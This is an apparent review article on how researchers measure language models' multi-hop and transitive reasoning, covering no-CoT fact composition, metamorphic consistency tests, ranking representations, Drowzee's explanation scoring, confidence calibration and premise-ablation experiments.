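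Greenblatt also checked that the questions were fair. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. For this model, raw accuracy is therefore nearly the same as composability. In the tests without written reasoning, models had to answer immediately, and any answer with text before it was marked wrong.

Repeating the question several times in the prompt helped the stronger models, and so did adding filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers.

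| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored only 3.9% on three hops. Newer models weren't always better; Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. All the models were at or near chance on four hops, a sharper drop than Gemini's other scores might suggest. If joining two facts succeeds 60% of the time, joining three should succeed about 36% of the time, close to the observed 34%, and joining four about 22%. This calculation is rough because the question templates differ, but the drop would fit a network that runs out of layers after the third lookup.

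Gemini's scores could be too high because some of its reasoning could have been hidden and gone unreported. Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate at a little under 10%, partly because a 20-token limit left little room for reasoning and because Gemini still failed on four-hop questions.

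On a subset of two-hop questions that Greenblatt expected to involve more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Scores for "two-hop reasoning" therefore depend on the dataset as well as the model. Most questions in SOCRATES also used numbers as bridges, and GPT-4o got nearly all of those wrong. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but Gemini's 60% shows clear progress on a similar kind of question.

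### Parallel and serial lookups

In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps. One test Gao proposed was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. In a related experiment by Greenblatt, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered this question correctly in all 128 attempts.

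Greenblatt then generated many similar questions. When asked to add two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0%. When asked to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. The second set used a slightly different mix of facts, but both models know the elements well, so the extra lookup must account for most of the drop.

A model can retrieve two numbers at the same time and then add them, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between parallel and serial lookups in small networks.

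The limit also appears to come more from recalling facts than from chaining them. When Greenblatt put a table of the relevant facts for every hop in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The table also makes the task easier in another way, because the model only has to match identical strings.

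### Results from later in 2026

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measure this progress on a common scale in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out steps, and estimated how long people take to answer each question. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The benchmarks include mathematics, code and puzzles, so the trend is only weak evidence about stored facts in particular.

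OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better than the trend predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a run of the same benchmarks on 7 September 2026. On one of them, n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The experiment with tables shows that a lookup task needn't draw on facts from training, so this score isn't evidence that Astra can chain ten facts from memory.

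A smaller, informal test used real facts. The tester wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. One question asked which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Other versions identified Belgrade through increasingly long descriptions, which started with the Danube, then moved to a city on the river, then to the person born in that city.

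| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

We would expect this steady decline if Astra works through the chain and sometimes fails at a step. An association between the starting point and the answer would also weaken with distance, but Einstein has no obvious connection with this element. Guessing is a bigger concern, because most surnames have four to nine letters. A model that recognises the form of the question therefore has only a few likely answers, and the 20% in the last row could be luck. All four versions also have the same answer, and running one prompt 20 times tests the model on only one question. The comparison with Sol is more convincing, because both models could guess and Astra did at least as well on every prompt.

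The interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of each model's 540 runs. The tester suspects that Astra's looped architecture explains the improvement, while OpenAI attributes it to greater general intelligence. Experiments on small looped networks make the tester's explanation plausible, but an outsider would need a version of Astra without the loop to test it.

### What a search for names can miss

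A search for an entity's name misses pages that refer to it in other ways. Adding aliases such as "America" and "the US" helps, but the search still misses descriptions. A page could state a conclusion about Scarlett Johansson while calling her only "the star of *Lost in Translation*". These omissions matter most for famous entities, which people describe in the greatest variety of ways.

Two names that never share a document can still end up close together in training, because developers often join several short documents into one long sequence. The model may then be able to connect them, depending on how the developer sets up training. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama combined two invented facts only when they appeared in the same document.

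Names that appear in the same document don't always give a model a usable shortcut. In one experiment, Karmim and colleagues added text to a small model's training data that named a person, their friend and a fact about the friend together. Two-hop accuracy stayed at about 2%, even for the people in that text. When the added sentences instead stated the derived fact directly, without the friend's name, accuracy rose to 54%. A filter that removes every question whose names share a document therefore probably removes many harmless ones, which is a reasonable loss for a stricter test. Similarly, the 85% figure for Compositional Celebrities counts all questions with a possible shortcut, whether or not GPT-3 used it.

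A model can also learn a conclusion from structured data and use it to answer a question in ordinary English. When Karmim and colleagues wrote the same derived facts as database triples, again without the friend's name, accuracy on such questions rose to 71%. Public corpora may not contain this kind of data. Developers can generate it, or whole sets of practice questions, from Wikidata with the same programs that produce the tests, and if they do so privately, no outside search will find it. Even a search of a public database dump could miss the facts, because Wikidata identifies entities by codes instead of names.

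Publishing a test's questions and answers puts its combinations of facts in a document that later models may train on. A page of SOCRATES questions with their answers, for example, puts each head entity next to its answer entity. For this reason, Greenblatt released the program that generates the two-number questions but removed the questions themselves, and asked users not to post new copies. A generator can produce new combinations for each new model only while enough unpublished combinations of facts remain.

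## Transitivity and the consistency of a model's own answers

A test can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which requires no answer key that could leak. Suppose a model says that A is faster than B and that B is faster than C, but denies that A is faster than C. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, and the experimenter can tell this without knowing how fast A, B or C is.

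Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. It suits generated questions because gaps in databases cause many errors in their answer keys. Drowzee also uses metamorphic testing, although it does derive an answer for each question.

### Counting contradictions

Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, turned transitivity into a test of this kind. Let v(A, B) be 1 if the model says that the relation holds from A to B, and 0 if it denies this. Then:

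violation rate = triples with v(A, B) = 1, v(B, C) = 1 and v(A, C) = 0 / triples with v(A, B) = 1 and v(B, C) = 1

The test excludes triples in which the model denies either premise. It needs few questions because each answer is part of many triples. Ten items give 90 questions, one for each ordered pair, and 720 ordered triples to check.

A violation rate means little without a baseline. A model that answers "yes" at random with probability p has an expected violation rate of 1 − p. This is 50% when p is 0.5, and it falls to 0%, the best possible score, when the model always answers "yes".

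Manino and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to recognise synonyms and categories (such as "animal" for "dog"). On random triples of words in four languages, the model broke transitivity in 61% to 81% of cases for synonyms and 61% to 74% for categories. It was clearly unreliable, but faulty inference may not explain all of these violations. Two random words are seldom related, so many of the premises the model accepted were probably false, and it may have been right to reject the conclusion. Ambiguous words such as "tank" can also break a chain.

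### Consistent but wrong

A model that has a whole ranking backwards never contradicts itself, so measuring how often a model is consistently wrong requires an answer key. Zhou, Li and colleagues used one in *LGMT* (2026). LGMT (logic-grounded metamorphic testing) starts from existing problems that give premises and ask whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. A program rewrites part of the problem's logic without changing its meaning, a language model turns the changed part back into English, and the model under test answers both versions.

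LGMT has 20 rewriting rules in four groups. Zhou and colleagues used them to make 3,091 pairs of problems and tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which wrote out their reasoning. The table shows how often a model's answers to the two problems in a pair differed, averaged over the models.

| What changes | Rules | Example | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 3 | Adding "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
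| Names | 2 | Replacing "social media application" with "property P" | 33.1% |
| Logical form of a statement | 10 | "All birds can fly" becomes "Everything either is not a bird or can fly" | 24.8% |
| Set of premises | 5 | Reordering or repeating the premises | 16.3% |

Overall violation rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. The result for renaming suggests that the models relied partly on what the words mean, not only on the logic. Few of the violations seem to come from bad rewriting. A language model screened 360 of them and flagged 54, and people who checked the flagged ones found four mistranslations. Including one misread answer, 1.4% of the 360 were false reports, though the screening may have missed others. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since two of the six models don't let users switch off random variation.

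The answer key makes it possible to divide the pairs into three groups. These are the results for DeepSeek Reasoner with four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Both answers right | Answers differ | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Request for written reasoning | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
| Solved examples | 61.9% | 26.1% | 12.0% |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 69.8% | 20.5% | 9.8% |

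The violation rate was almost the same whether the prompt contained only the question or also included solved examples with reasoning, but the model got both versions right 20 percentage points more often with the examples. Asking for written reasoning without examples made the model more accurate but less consistent, because many of its previous wrong answers had been consistent. A low violation rate is therefore a poor reason to prefer a model or prompt unless accuracy is also known.

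In a second paper, also called *LGMT*, Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) describe a tool that lets users add their own rewriting rules. It tries each new rule on five sample problems and uses a theorem prover to reject any rule that changes a problem's meaning.

### Passing with only one of the steps

A model can also satisfy transitivity while ignoring one of the premises. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) reports a case of this in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" implies that a boy was playing a guitar, which implies that a kid was playing a guitar. The first step fails if "hoped" replaces "realized", and the second fails if the final sentence is unrelated.

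They trained BERT on examples of each step separately, then tested it on combinations. They also gave some of the combinations to people.

| First step | Second step | Does the conclusion follow? | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Yes | 100% | 98.8% |
| Holds | Fails | No | 8.9% | 98.8% |
| Fails | Holds | No | 100% | 44.9% |
| Fails | Fails | No | 100% | 99.6% |

BERT had apparently learned to look only at the verb. Its violation rate would be zero, since it always accepted the conclusion when both steps held, and even its overall accuracy was a respectable 77%. Only the cases in which the second step fails revealed the problem. (People had trouble elsewhere, and tended to treat what someone merely believed as true.)

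BERT got everything right once its training included combined examples with just four of the verbs. But accuracy also improved when Yanaka and colleagues left out the separate examples of the second step, so BERT was probably matching new combinations to similar ones from training. BERT is an old and small model, but a test with the same flaw would also make a new model's reasoning look better than it is.

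### One score for each item

A model can answer all comparisons such as "faster than" from one number per item, which isn't true of other two-hop questions. If it stores a score s for each animal and says that A is faster than B whenever s(A) > s(B), its answers are always transitive, so the violation rate is 0% even if the scores are random. Conversely, any complete and consistent set of answers about which of two items ranks higher could have come from such a list of scores. The violation rate therefore can't show whether a model chained the premises or compared two numbers.

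Ranking items by score would not help a model answer a composition question. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the model needs to have stored who sings the song and who that singer's mother is.

A model may need to learn very little to answer most questions about a ranking. For example, if the training text states that A is above B, B above C, C above D, and D above E, six pairs are left to derive: A–C, A–D, A–E, B–D, B–E and C–E. In the text, A is always the higher item and E always the lower one, so a model that has learned only these two facts gets five of the six pairs right. The exception is B–D, which includes neither A nor E. B and D each appear once as the higher item and once as the lower one, so counting how often each is higher or lower doesn't help. A model that guesses on B–D and gets the other five right scores 92% on average.

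Longer rankings reduce the problem. With n items, (n − 3)(n − 4)/2 of the derived pairs avoid both ends.

| Items | Derived pairs | Pairs without an end item | Expected score from knowing only the end items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 92% |
| 7 | 15 | 6 | 80% |
| 10 | 36 | 21 | 71% |
| 20 | 171 | 136 | 60% |

Even with 20 items, the end items lift the score ten points above chance, so researchers should report pairs without an end item separately.

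### What networks learn from neighbouring pairs

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on neighbouring pairs from a ranking of seven items and tested them on the other pairs. When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the transformers could store it in their weights, and they then did better than chance however far apart the two items were in the ranking. They did best on pairs that were far apart and on pairs that included the first or last item, as people and animals do.

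In another experiment, every training sequence had a new ranking, and the prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs. The network learned to find the pair in the list and copy the answer. On pairs that weren't in the list, it succeeded only if one of the items was an end item. It did learn the inference when the training included distant pairs. But neighbouring pairs alone don't indicate that the relation is transitive, so Geerts and colleagues treat the result as evidence of how networks tend to generalise rather than what they can do. The fixed-ranking network's training data didn't indicate transitivity either, much as the training data for Kassner and colleagues' BERT didn't indicate that random relations were symmetric.

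Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, offers an explanation for the tendency to rank. Weight decay favours small numbers, while the training examples require each item's score to differ from its neighbour's by at least some margin γ. With the items numbered from lowest to highest, the network has to

minimise Σ sᵢ², subject to sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

The solution is a set of evenly spaced scores centred on zero. For A to E with γ = 1, these are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. No training example mentions B and D together, but B's score of 1 is greater than D's score of −1, so the pair is ordered correctly. Distant pairs are easier because a small error in the scores could reverse C and D but not A and E.

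Singh's single-layer networks, trained on 10 to 20 items, arranged the items' vectors roughly along a line. For 15 items, the correlation between position and true rank was 0.96. The end items lay further out than the formula predicts, probably because real training only penalises small gaps instead of enforcing a strict minimum, which widens the outer gaps. The arrangement was also temporary. Accuracy on distant pairs rose late in training and then fell, and Singh reports each network at its best point.

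Language models trained on ordinary text show traces of the same structure. Singh found that Qwen2.5-1.5B represents digits and size words in approximate order. The order was weaker for months, which form a cycle and so don't fit on a line. Geerts and colleagues prompted seven language models to imagine the items in a problem either on a number line or on a circle, and all but the smallest did better with the line. The benefit was greatest when the premises contradicted real-world knowledge, so an order learned in training couldn't help.

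### Categories

A single score for each category isn't enough, because categories form a tree. Dogs and oaks may be equally far below "living thing", but neither is a kind of the other. A model could still avoid chaining by representing each category as a region that contains the regions of its subcategories. Researchers usually look for such structure by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's vectors for two words and predicts whether one is a kind of the other.

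In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) review the earlier studies. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) probed BERT and got above 90% accuracy when one of the two words had appeared in the probe's training data, but below 60% when neither had. They warned that a high score doesn't show that BERT understands a concept. In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) used probes to reconstruct part of WordNet's hierarchy from nine models, and found that all nine encoded it with some errors.

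Lin and Ng (2022) tested transitivity more directly in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, using about 4,000 pairs. When the probe classified both premises correctly, it got the conclusion right about 80% of the time, so the violation rate was about 20%, far below the 72% that Manino and colleagues found for English categories. The two studies used different models, and Lin and Ng started from true chains, whereas Manino and colleagues started from random words and counted any premises the model accepted.

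Cao and colleagues object that these later probes were trained on a mix of direct pairs, such as robin and bird, and indirect ones, such as robin and animal. A probe could therefore learn transitivity from its own training rather than from the language model. They trained their own probe only on direct pairs and tested it on 40,085 indirect pairs of word senses, two to nine steps apart. Their score is the probe's F1 minus the F1 of a probe trained on random vectors, so zero means the model's vectors didn't help.

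| Model | Direct pairs | Indirect pairs (average) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ModernBERT | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.19 | −0.02 |

Scores fell as distance increased, and even LLaMA's was below zero at nine steps. This is evidence against neatly nested regions, at least ones that a simple probe can find in the final layer. It is weaker evidence of how these models would answer questions, since a model might easily answer that a robin is an animal even if the probe failed on that pair.

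### Is a ranking a form of reasoning?

The case for counting it also applies to the stored graphs of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, because a network that places B above D after seeing only neighbouring pairs has combined facts that never appear together in a training example. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* that people do something similar when they judge that windmills are larger than toasters, a comparison they have probably never considered.

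The objection is that the network never applies the rule. Its answers are transitive because it compares scores, and the order of numbers is transitive. They would be transitive even for a relation that isn't, such as "beat at chess", where A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. A list of scores also contains no intermediate steps, and a new premise has no effect on the answers until something changes the scores.

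Both arguments are right, but they apply to different stages. A network that learns a ranking makes the inference during training, while a network that chains premises makes it when asked the question. A correct answer about B and D shows that the network has integrated the premises, but is not evidence that it can chain them when asked. Averaging such questions with composition questions into one "multi-hop" score would hide this difference.

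Russin and colleagues tried to distinguish comparing stored ranks from chaining premises by varying the distance between items in an order. Stored ranks should be easier to compare when they are far apart, whereas a longer chain has more steps that can go wrong. Forty people learned an order of seven items, then answered questions about those items from memory and about new items from premises on the screen. Accuracy rose with distance for the learned items and fell with distance for the new ones. People took longer over distant pairs only when the items were new.

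Language models answered questions about real rankings, such as countries by population, without any premises, and questions about the heights of invented people with the premises in the prompt. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose as the two items got farther apart in the real rankings and fell as they got farther apart in the invented ones. When models wrote out their reasoning about the invented people, 18 of 19 used more tokens for pairs that were farther apart.

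However, the population questions are a weak test of inference. The training text gives populations as numbers, so a model can compare two stored values without having learned which of two neighbouring countries is larger. A fall in accuracy with distance does not prove chaining either, because Cao and colleagues' scores also did this, and their probe works in a single step.

Interventions inside the network provide more convincing evidence. Russin and colleagues erased the direction in Qwen3-32B's vectors that encodes rank, which impaired the model's answers from memory but not its written reasoning from premises. Disabling 32 attention heads that attend to the premises impaired the written reasoning but not the answers from memory. The two abilities therefore depend on largely separate parts of the model.

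Russin and colleagues gave models premises that reversed a real ranking, such as US states by population. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and ranking, models answering without written reasoning did worse on these premises than on premises that matched the real order. Accuracy on the reversed premises rose with more written reasoning in 98 of the 110 combinations.

These are the main measurements that could tell a stored ranking from a chain of premises:

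| Measurement | Stored ranking | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on more distant pairs | Higher | Lower |
| Time or written steps for more distant pairs | About the same | More |
| Premises that reverse a known order | Answers follow the known order | Answers follow the premises |
| Relations that aren't transitive | Answers are transitive anyway | The model can leave the rule out |
| Items on separate branches | A single score always puts one above the other | No chain connects them |

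Branches are the easiest of these to build into a generator. *Boule or Baguette* (2026) describes a task with symbols arranged in several branches. A model trains on pairs up to a fixed distance apart and is then tested on pairs that are further apart.

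## Checking written reasoning steps against the rule's derivation

When a model writes out its reasoning, a test can check the steps as well as the answer. Checking the steps usually takes a human reader, or a second language model whose judgement also needs checking. It is simpler for generated questions, because a program can compare the model's steps with the premises and rule that the generator saved when it derived the answer.

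Li and colleagues give an example of the errors such a comparison can catch. Their generator, Drowzee, generated a question about whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. Both served in the First World War, so the correct answer is "yes", which Llama 2 7B gave. But its explanation was that Karbyshev had fought in the Chechen Wars, and that he was born in 1960 and was therefore alive during the Second World War. Karbyshev died in 1945. A test that checked only the answer would have counted this as successful reasoning.

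### How Drowzee scores an explanation

Li and colleagues collected 1,647,206 triples about 54,483 entities from Wikidata and Wikipedia, covering nine subject areas. They applied their rules in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. They used five types of rule: negation, symmetry, inversion, transitivity and composite rules that chain several basic ones. The question about the two men comes from a composite rule, which links two people if the same war appears in both their records.

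Templates turned the derived triples into 7,200 yes-or-no questions, and a language model improved the wording. Opposites of the derived facts gave questions whose answer is "no". For example, one question is whether the symptoms of Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease are totally different. Its answer is "no" because, according to the answer key, the two diseases can share similar symptoms.

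The prompt told the model to think step by step, to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and then to list the knowledge it had used as separate statements. Software extracted triples from this list and arranged them as a graph, with entities as points and relations as the lines between them. It did the same with the reference facts and compared the two graphs:

similarity = items in both graphs / items in either graph

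Drowzee calculates this score separately for entities and relations, treating synonyms as the same item. A response passes only if both scores are at least 0.8.

The formula can be too strict, because a true but unnecessary statement can cause a response to be marked as an error. Suppose the question is whether Kinkaku-ji is in Japan, and the reference contains only two premises, that Kinkaku-ji is in Kyoto and that Kyoto is in Japan. A model that lists both and adds that Japan is in Asia has named four entities, three of which are in the reference. Its score is 0.75, and Drowzee marks the response as an error.

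It can also be too lenient, because Li and colleagues treat two lines as identical if their relations have the same meaning, whichever entities they connect. A model that wrote that Japan is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Kinkaku-ji would score 1 on both measures because it used the right three entities and the right relation. Li and colleagues deliberately ignore the order of the statements, which is reasonable for a rule with two premises, but the order of the entities within each statement matters.

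To choose the threshold, they examined 30 responses from each subject area, 270 in all, and found that every response scoring below 0.8 was wrong. They used Laplace's rule of succession to estimate that (270 + 1)/(270 + 2), or 99.6%, of flagged responses are errors. So extra true statements may have caused little trouble in practice. But they picked the threshold using these same responses, and the estimate doesn't cover errors that score above 0.8.

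### What the error rates measure

Li and colleagues tested six models. Error rates ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst model, with GPT-3.5 at 42.1%. The larger open models, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, did better than GPT-3.5, while the smaller ones did worse. All the models had particular trouble with mathematics and the natural sciences, where many questions concerned obscure astronomical objects.

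The published algorithm compares the listed facts with the reference but never compares "yes" or "no" with the answer key, so these percentages aren't shares of wrong answers. This makes guessing less of a problem, since a lucky "yes" with invented facts still fails. But a model can list the right facts, draw the wrong conclusion and pass. Mistral 7B made this kind of mistake when its own statements about the 1874 Canadian federal election implied "yes" and it answered otherwise. Li and colleagues present this as a typical faulty inference, but their algorithm would catch it only if the listed facts also differed from the reference.

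Refusals also distort error rates. Drowzee counts "I don't know" as correct because the reply is honest, so a model that always gave that reply would have an error rate of 0%. A cautious model can therefore have a lower error rate than one that reasons better but attempts more questions.

According to Li and colleagues, faulty inference accounted for about half of the errors on average and faulty knowledge for about 40%, while 8% to 21% involved both. They conclude that weak reasoning is the main cause, but the evidence for this is thin. Their algorithm attributes mismatched relations to faulty inference and mismatched entities to faulty knowledge. By that standard, a model that writes "Kyoto was once the capital of Japan" instead of "Kyoto is in Japan" has made a faulty inference, although both statements are true. They also had GPT-4 sort the errors, and a manual review of 100 cases found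 it was right about 71% of the time. If GPT-4 mislabelled enough knowledge errors as inference errors, faulty knowledge could be the bigger problem.

Li and colleagues also don't describe searching training text for the conclusions. Many of the conclusions concern well-known people and places, so the training text may well state them. This matters a great deal for anyone who wants to treat the other 75% of GPT-4's responses as evidence of reasoning. It matters less for finding errors, because having already read a conclusion should only make the question easier for a model.

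They tried to repair the errors by editing derived facts into the open models. About 150 edits helped, but after more than 1,000 the models produced many meaningless responses. Even a successful edit adds only one conclusion and doesn't improve the model's ability to infer others.

### Questions about dates

Rules about time avoid two of these weaknesses, since they have no exceptions and can produce combinations that nobody is likely to have written down. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, added them to Drowzee. The generator picks an event with a known start and end, a year t, and a period from a to b years after t. It then asks whether the event was under way at some point in that period, or throughout it. For an event that lasted from year s to year e, the answer is "yes" under these conditions:

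- at some point in the period: s − b ≤ t ≤ e − a
- throughout the period: s − a ≤ t ≤ e − b

The Victorian era lasted from 1837 to 1901. Someone in 1800 could truthfully say that it would occur within 40 years, because that statement is true in any year from 1797 to 1901. They could not truthfully say that it would last throughout the period from 30 to 50 years later, because that is true only in years from 1807 to 1851. Other questions combine two events, such as the life of Charles Dickens and the Victorian era. The researchers proved that their program answers every question of this form correctly, so an error in the answer key can come only from a wrong date or unclear wording.

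These questions also make it easier to separate knowledge from inference, because they require only a few dates. When asked whether the television series *Ben 10* aired in the first three years after 2000, Claude 3.5 correctly gave its run as December 2005 to April 2008, but then placed that run within 2001 to 2003.

Across nine models and 1,800 questions, error rates ranged from 16.7% to 39.2%, lower than on the original questions. The two sets differ in subject and wording as well as in their rules, so the lower rates don't show that reasoning about time is easier. The templates use phrases such as "globally happen" for "last throughout", so some errors may come from misunderstanding the question. Negation caused the fewest errors.

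The same paper repeats the original test with three more models and finds that composite rules caused the most errors, whereas transitive rules caused the most in the 2024 paper. The hardest type of rule evidently depends on the models, or the difference between the two types is too small to be reliable.

### Confidence in the facts and in the reasoning

A model's confidence might show which of its explanations to trust. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, using 10,000 questions from Drowzee's generator. They reviewed the relations by hand and kept 476. Models had to answer "yes" or "no" even when unsure, so they could not gain by refusing. Each model also separately estimated the probability that its answer, its facts and its reasoning were correct.

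| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence in the answer | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |

Guessing would get half of these questions right, so 63% is a modest result. GPT-3.5's 35% is too far below half for guessing alone to explain it. The model may answer "no" whenever it fails to identify a connection, which would lower its score if most of the correct answers are "yes".

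Stated confidence was nearly useless for comparing models, since GPT-3.5 was as confident as GPT-4o but about half as accurate. Within a single model, confidence helped predict which answers were right, but it explained at most 8% of the variation. People were much better calibrated. On 2,000 of the questions, they got 66% right and estimated that they had got 70% right.

Sun and colleagues also multiplied each model's confidence in its facts by its confidence in its reasoning. The product was lower than the model's confidence in its answer, which they interpret as a conjunction fallacy, or rating a combination of events too likely. However, an answer to a yes-or-no question can be right even when the steps are wrong, as with the two men in the war. If a model has a 90% chance of getting all the steps right and guesses correctly half the time otherwise, its answer has a 95% chance of being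 right. A well-calibrated model should therefore report a gap between the two figures. These models, though, were still overconfident by 16 to 52 points when the researchers used the product in place of confidence in the answer.

The study scores explanations differently from Drowzee. One version of its fact score finds the closest match for each reference fact and ignores everything else, so true but unnecessary statements don't lower the score. A separate reasoning score compares relations, but it leaves out any statement whose relation and object both differ from the reference, so some of the worst mistakes don't affect it. Both scores rose with the models' stated confidence, though with 10,000 questions even a weak association would be statistically significant.

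The researchers say that generating the questions guarantees minimal overlap with training data, but they don't describe any search to confirm this. They also found a practical reason to check explanations. When people saw a model's answer and its stated confidence, their accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points more than in a control group, but their overconfidence also rose by about 8 points more.

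### Altering the premises

Comparing an explanation with the derivation can show that the explanation is correct, but not that the answer depended on it. One way to test dependence is to damage the premises and see whether the answer changes. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) did this with QASC and Bamboogle, two sets of questions that each require two facts. QASC has multiple-choice questions about school science. Bamboogle has open questions chosen because a popular search engine could not answer them correctly. The researchers rewrote 112 of the Bamboogle questions so that each had two facts joined by a shared term.

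The experiments used Flan-T5 XXL, which had already been trained on QASC, and two sizes of LLaMA 2. The standard prompt gave both facts and three solved examples that showed the model writing the deduction ("Therefore, ...") before the answer. The table shows accuracy on QASC and, for Bamboogle, a score from 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Prompt | LLaMA 2 13B, QASC | Flan-T5, QASC | LLaMA 2 13B, Bamboogle | Flan-T5, Bamboogle |
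|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts and a written deduction | 90 | 97 | 74 | 96 |
| Both facts, answer only | 77 | 99 | 56 | 94 |
| First fact, answer only | 71 | 94 | 28 | 37 |
| Second fact, answer only | 60 | 95 | 10 | 95 |
| No facts, answer only | 55 | 79 | 6 | 22 |
| Deduction, words shared by the facts removed | 88 | 90 | 70 | 84 |
| Deduction, words in each fact shuffled | Little change | Little change | 63 | 77 |

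The rule connects two facts, such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", through the words they share, so it no longer applies when those words are removed. Yet removing them lowered LLaMA 2 13B's score by only two points on QASC and four on Bamboogle. Shuffling the words did little more damage on QASC. The models weren't restoring the original order, since when asked to do only that, LLaMA 2 succeeded with 10% of the sentences and Flan-T5 with 21%.

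Removing the answer's words from the facts lowered the two models' scores on QASC by 15 and 14 points. Mehrafarin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models look for answer words instead of reasoning. But removing the answer also destroys the second premise, so a model that reasoned perfectly would lose points too. Comparing this with the effect of removing the connecting term is more informative, because a model that chains the facts needs both the connecting term and the answer, while a model that spots likely answers needs only the answer.

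The researchers then replaced names, dates and numbers in the Bamboogle answers with gibberish, to stop models from answering "When" questions just by looking for a date. LLaMA 2's score fell from 74 to 49, while Flan-T5's rose from 96 to 97. The researchers suggest that training on reasoning questions may have taught Flan-T5 something like transitive reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Flan-T5 could find the answer without the first premise, since it scored 95 with the second premise alone, and that it can copy a gibberish word as easily as a real one.

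These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it can expose a deduction that looks correct but that the model didn't need. A generator could apply it automatically by deleting each premise in turn, much as some generators already delete a question's conditions to check that each one matters.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Newer models also reach right answers through faulty explanations. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, distinguish two kinds of flaw. A step may be false or illogical, or every step may be sound but the explanation as a whole omits something necessary or includes something redundant. Comparing the explanation with a saved derivation could reveal both kinds, since the derivation specifies which facts are needed and what follows from them.

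Ling and colleagues also tested whether models reason badly because they are unsure of the answer. They gave four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the correct answer and asked them to find mistakes in worked solutions. Knowing the answer made a significant difference in only one of 12 comparisons, and the effect there was tiny. In a second test, the models wrote their own explanations, and knowing the answer consistently improved these explanations on only one of four datasets.

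The first test measures how well models check reasoning rather than produce it, so it is weak evidence about why models make mistakes. It is more useful as a warning about using small language models as graders. With or without the answer, the models correctly identified the first wrong step in only 58% to 67% of cases, so an answer key is evidently not enough to make them reliable judges of someone else's steps. The premises and rule saved by a generator would give such a grader much more information, or make it unnecessary.

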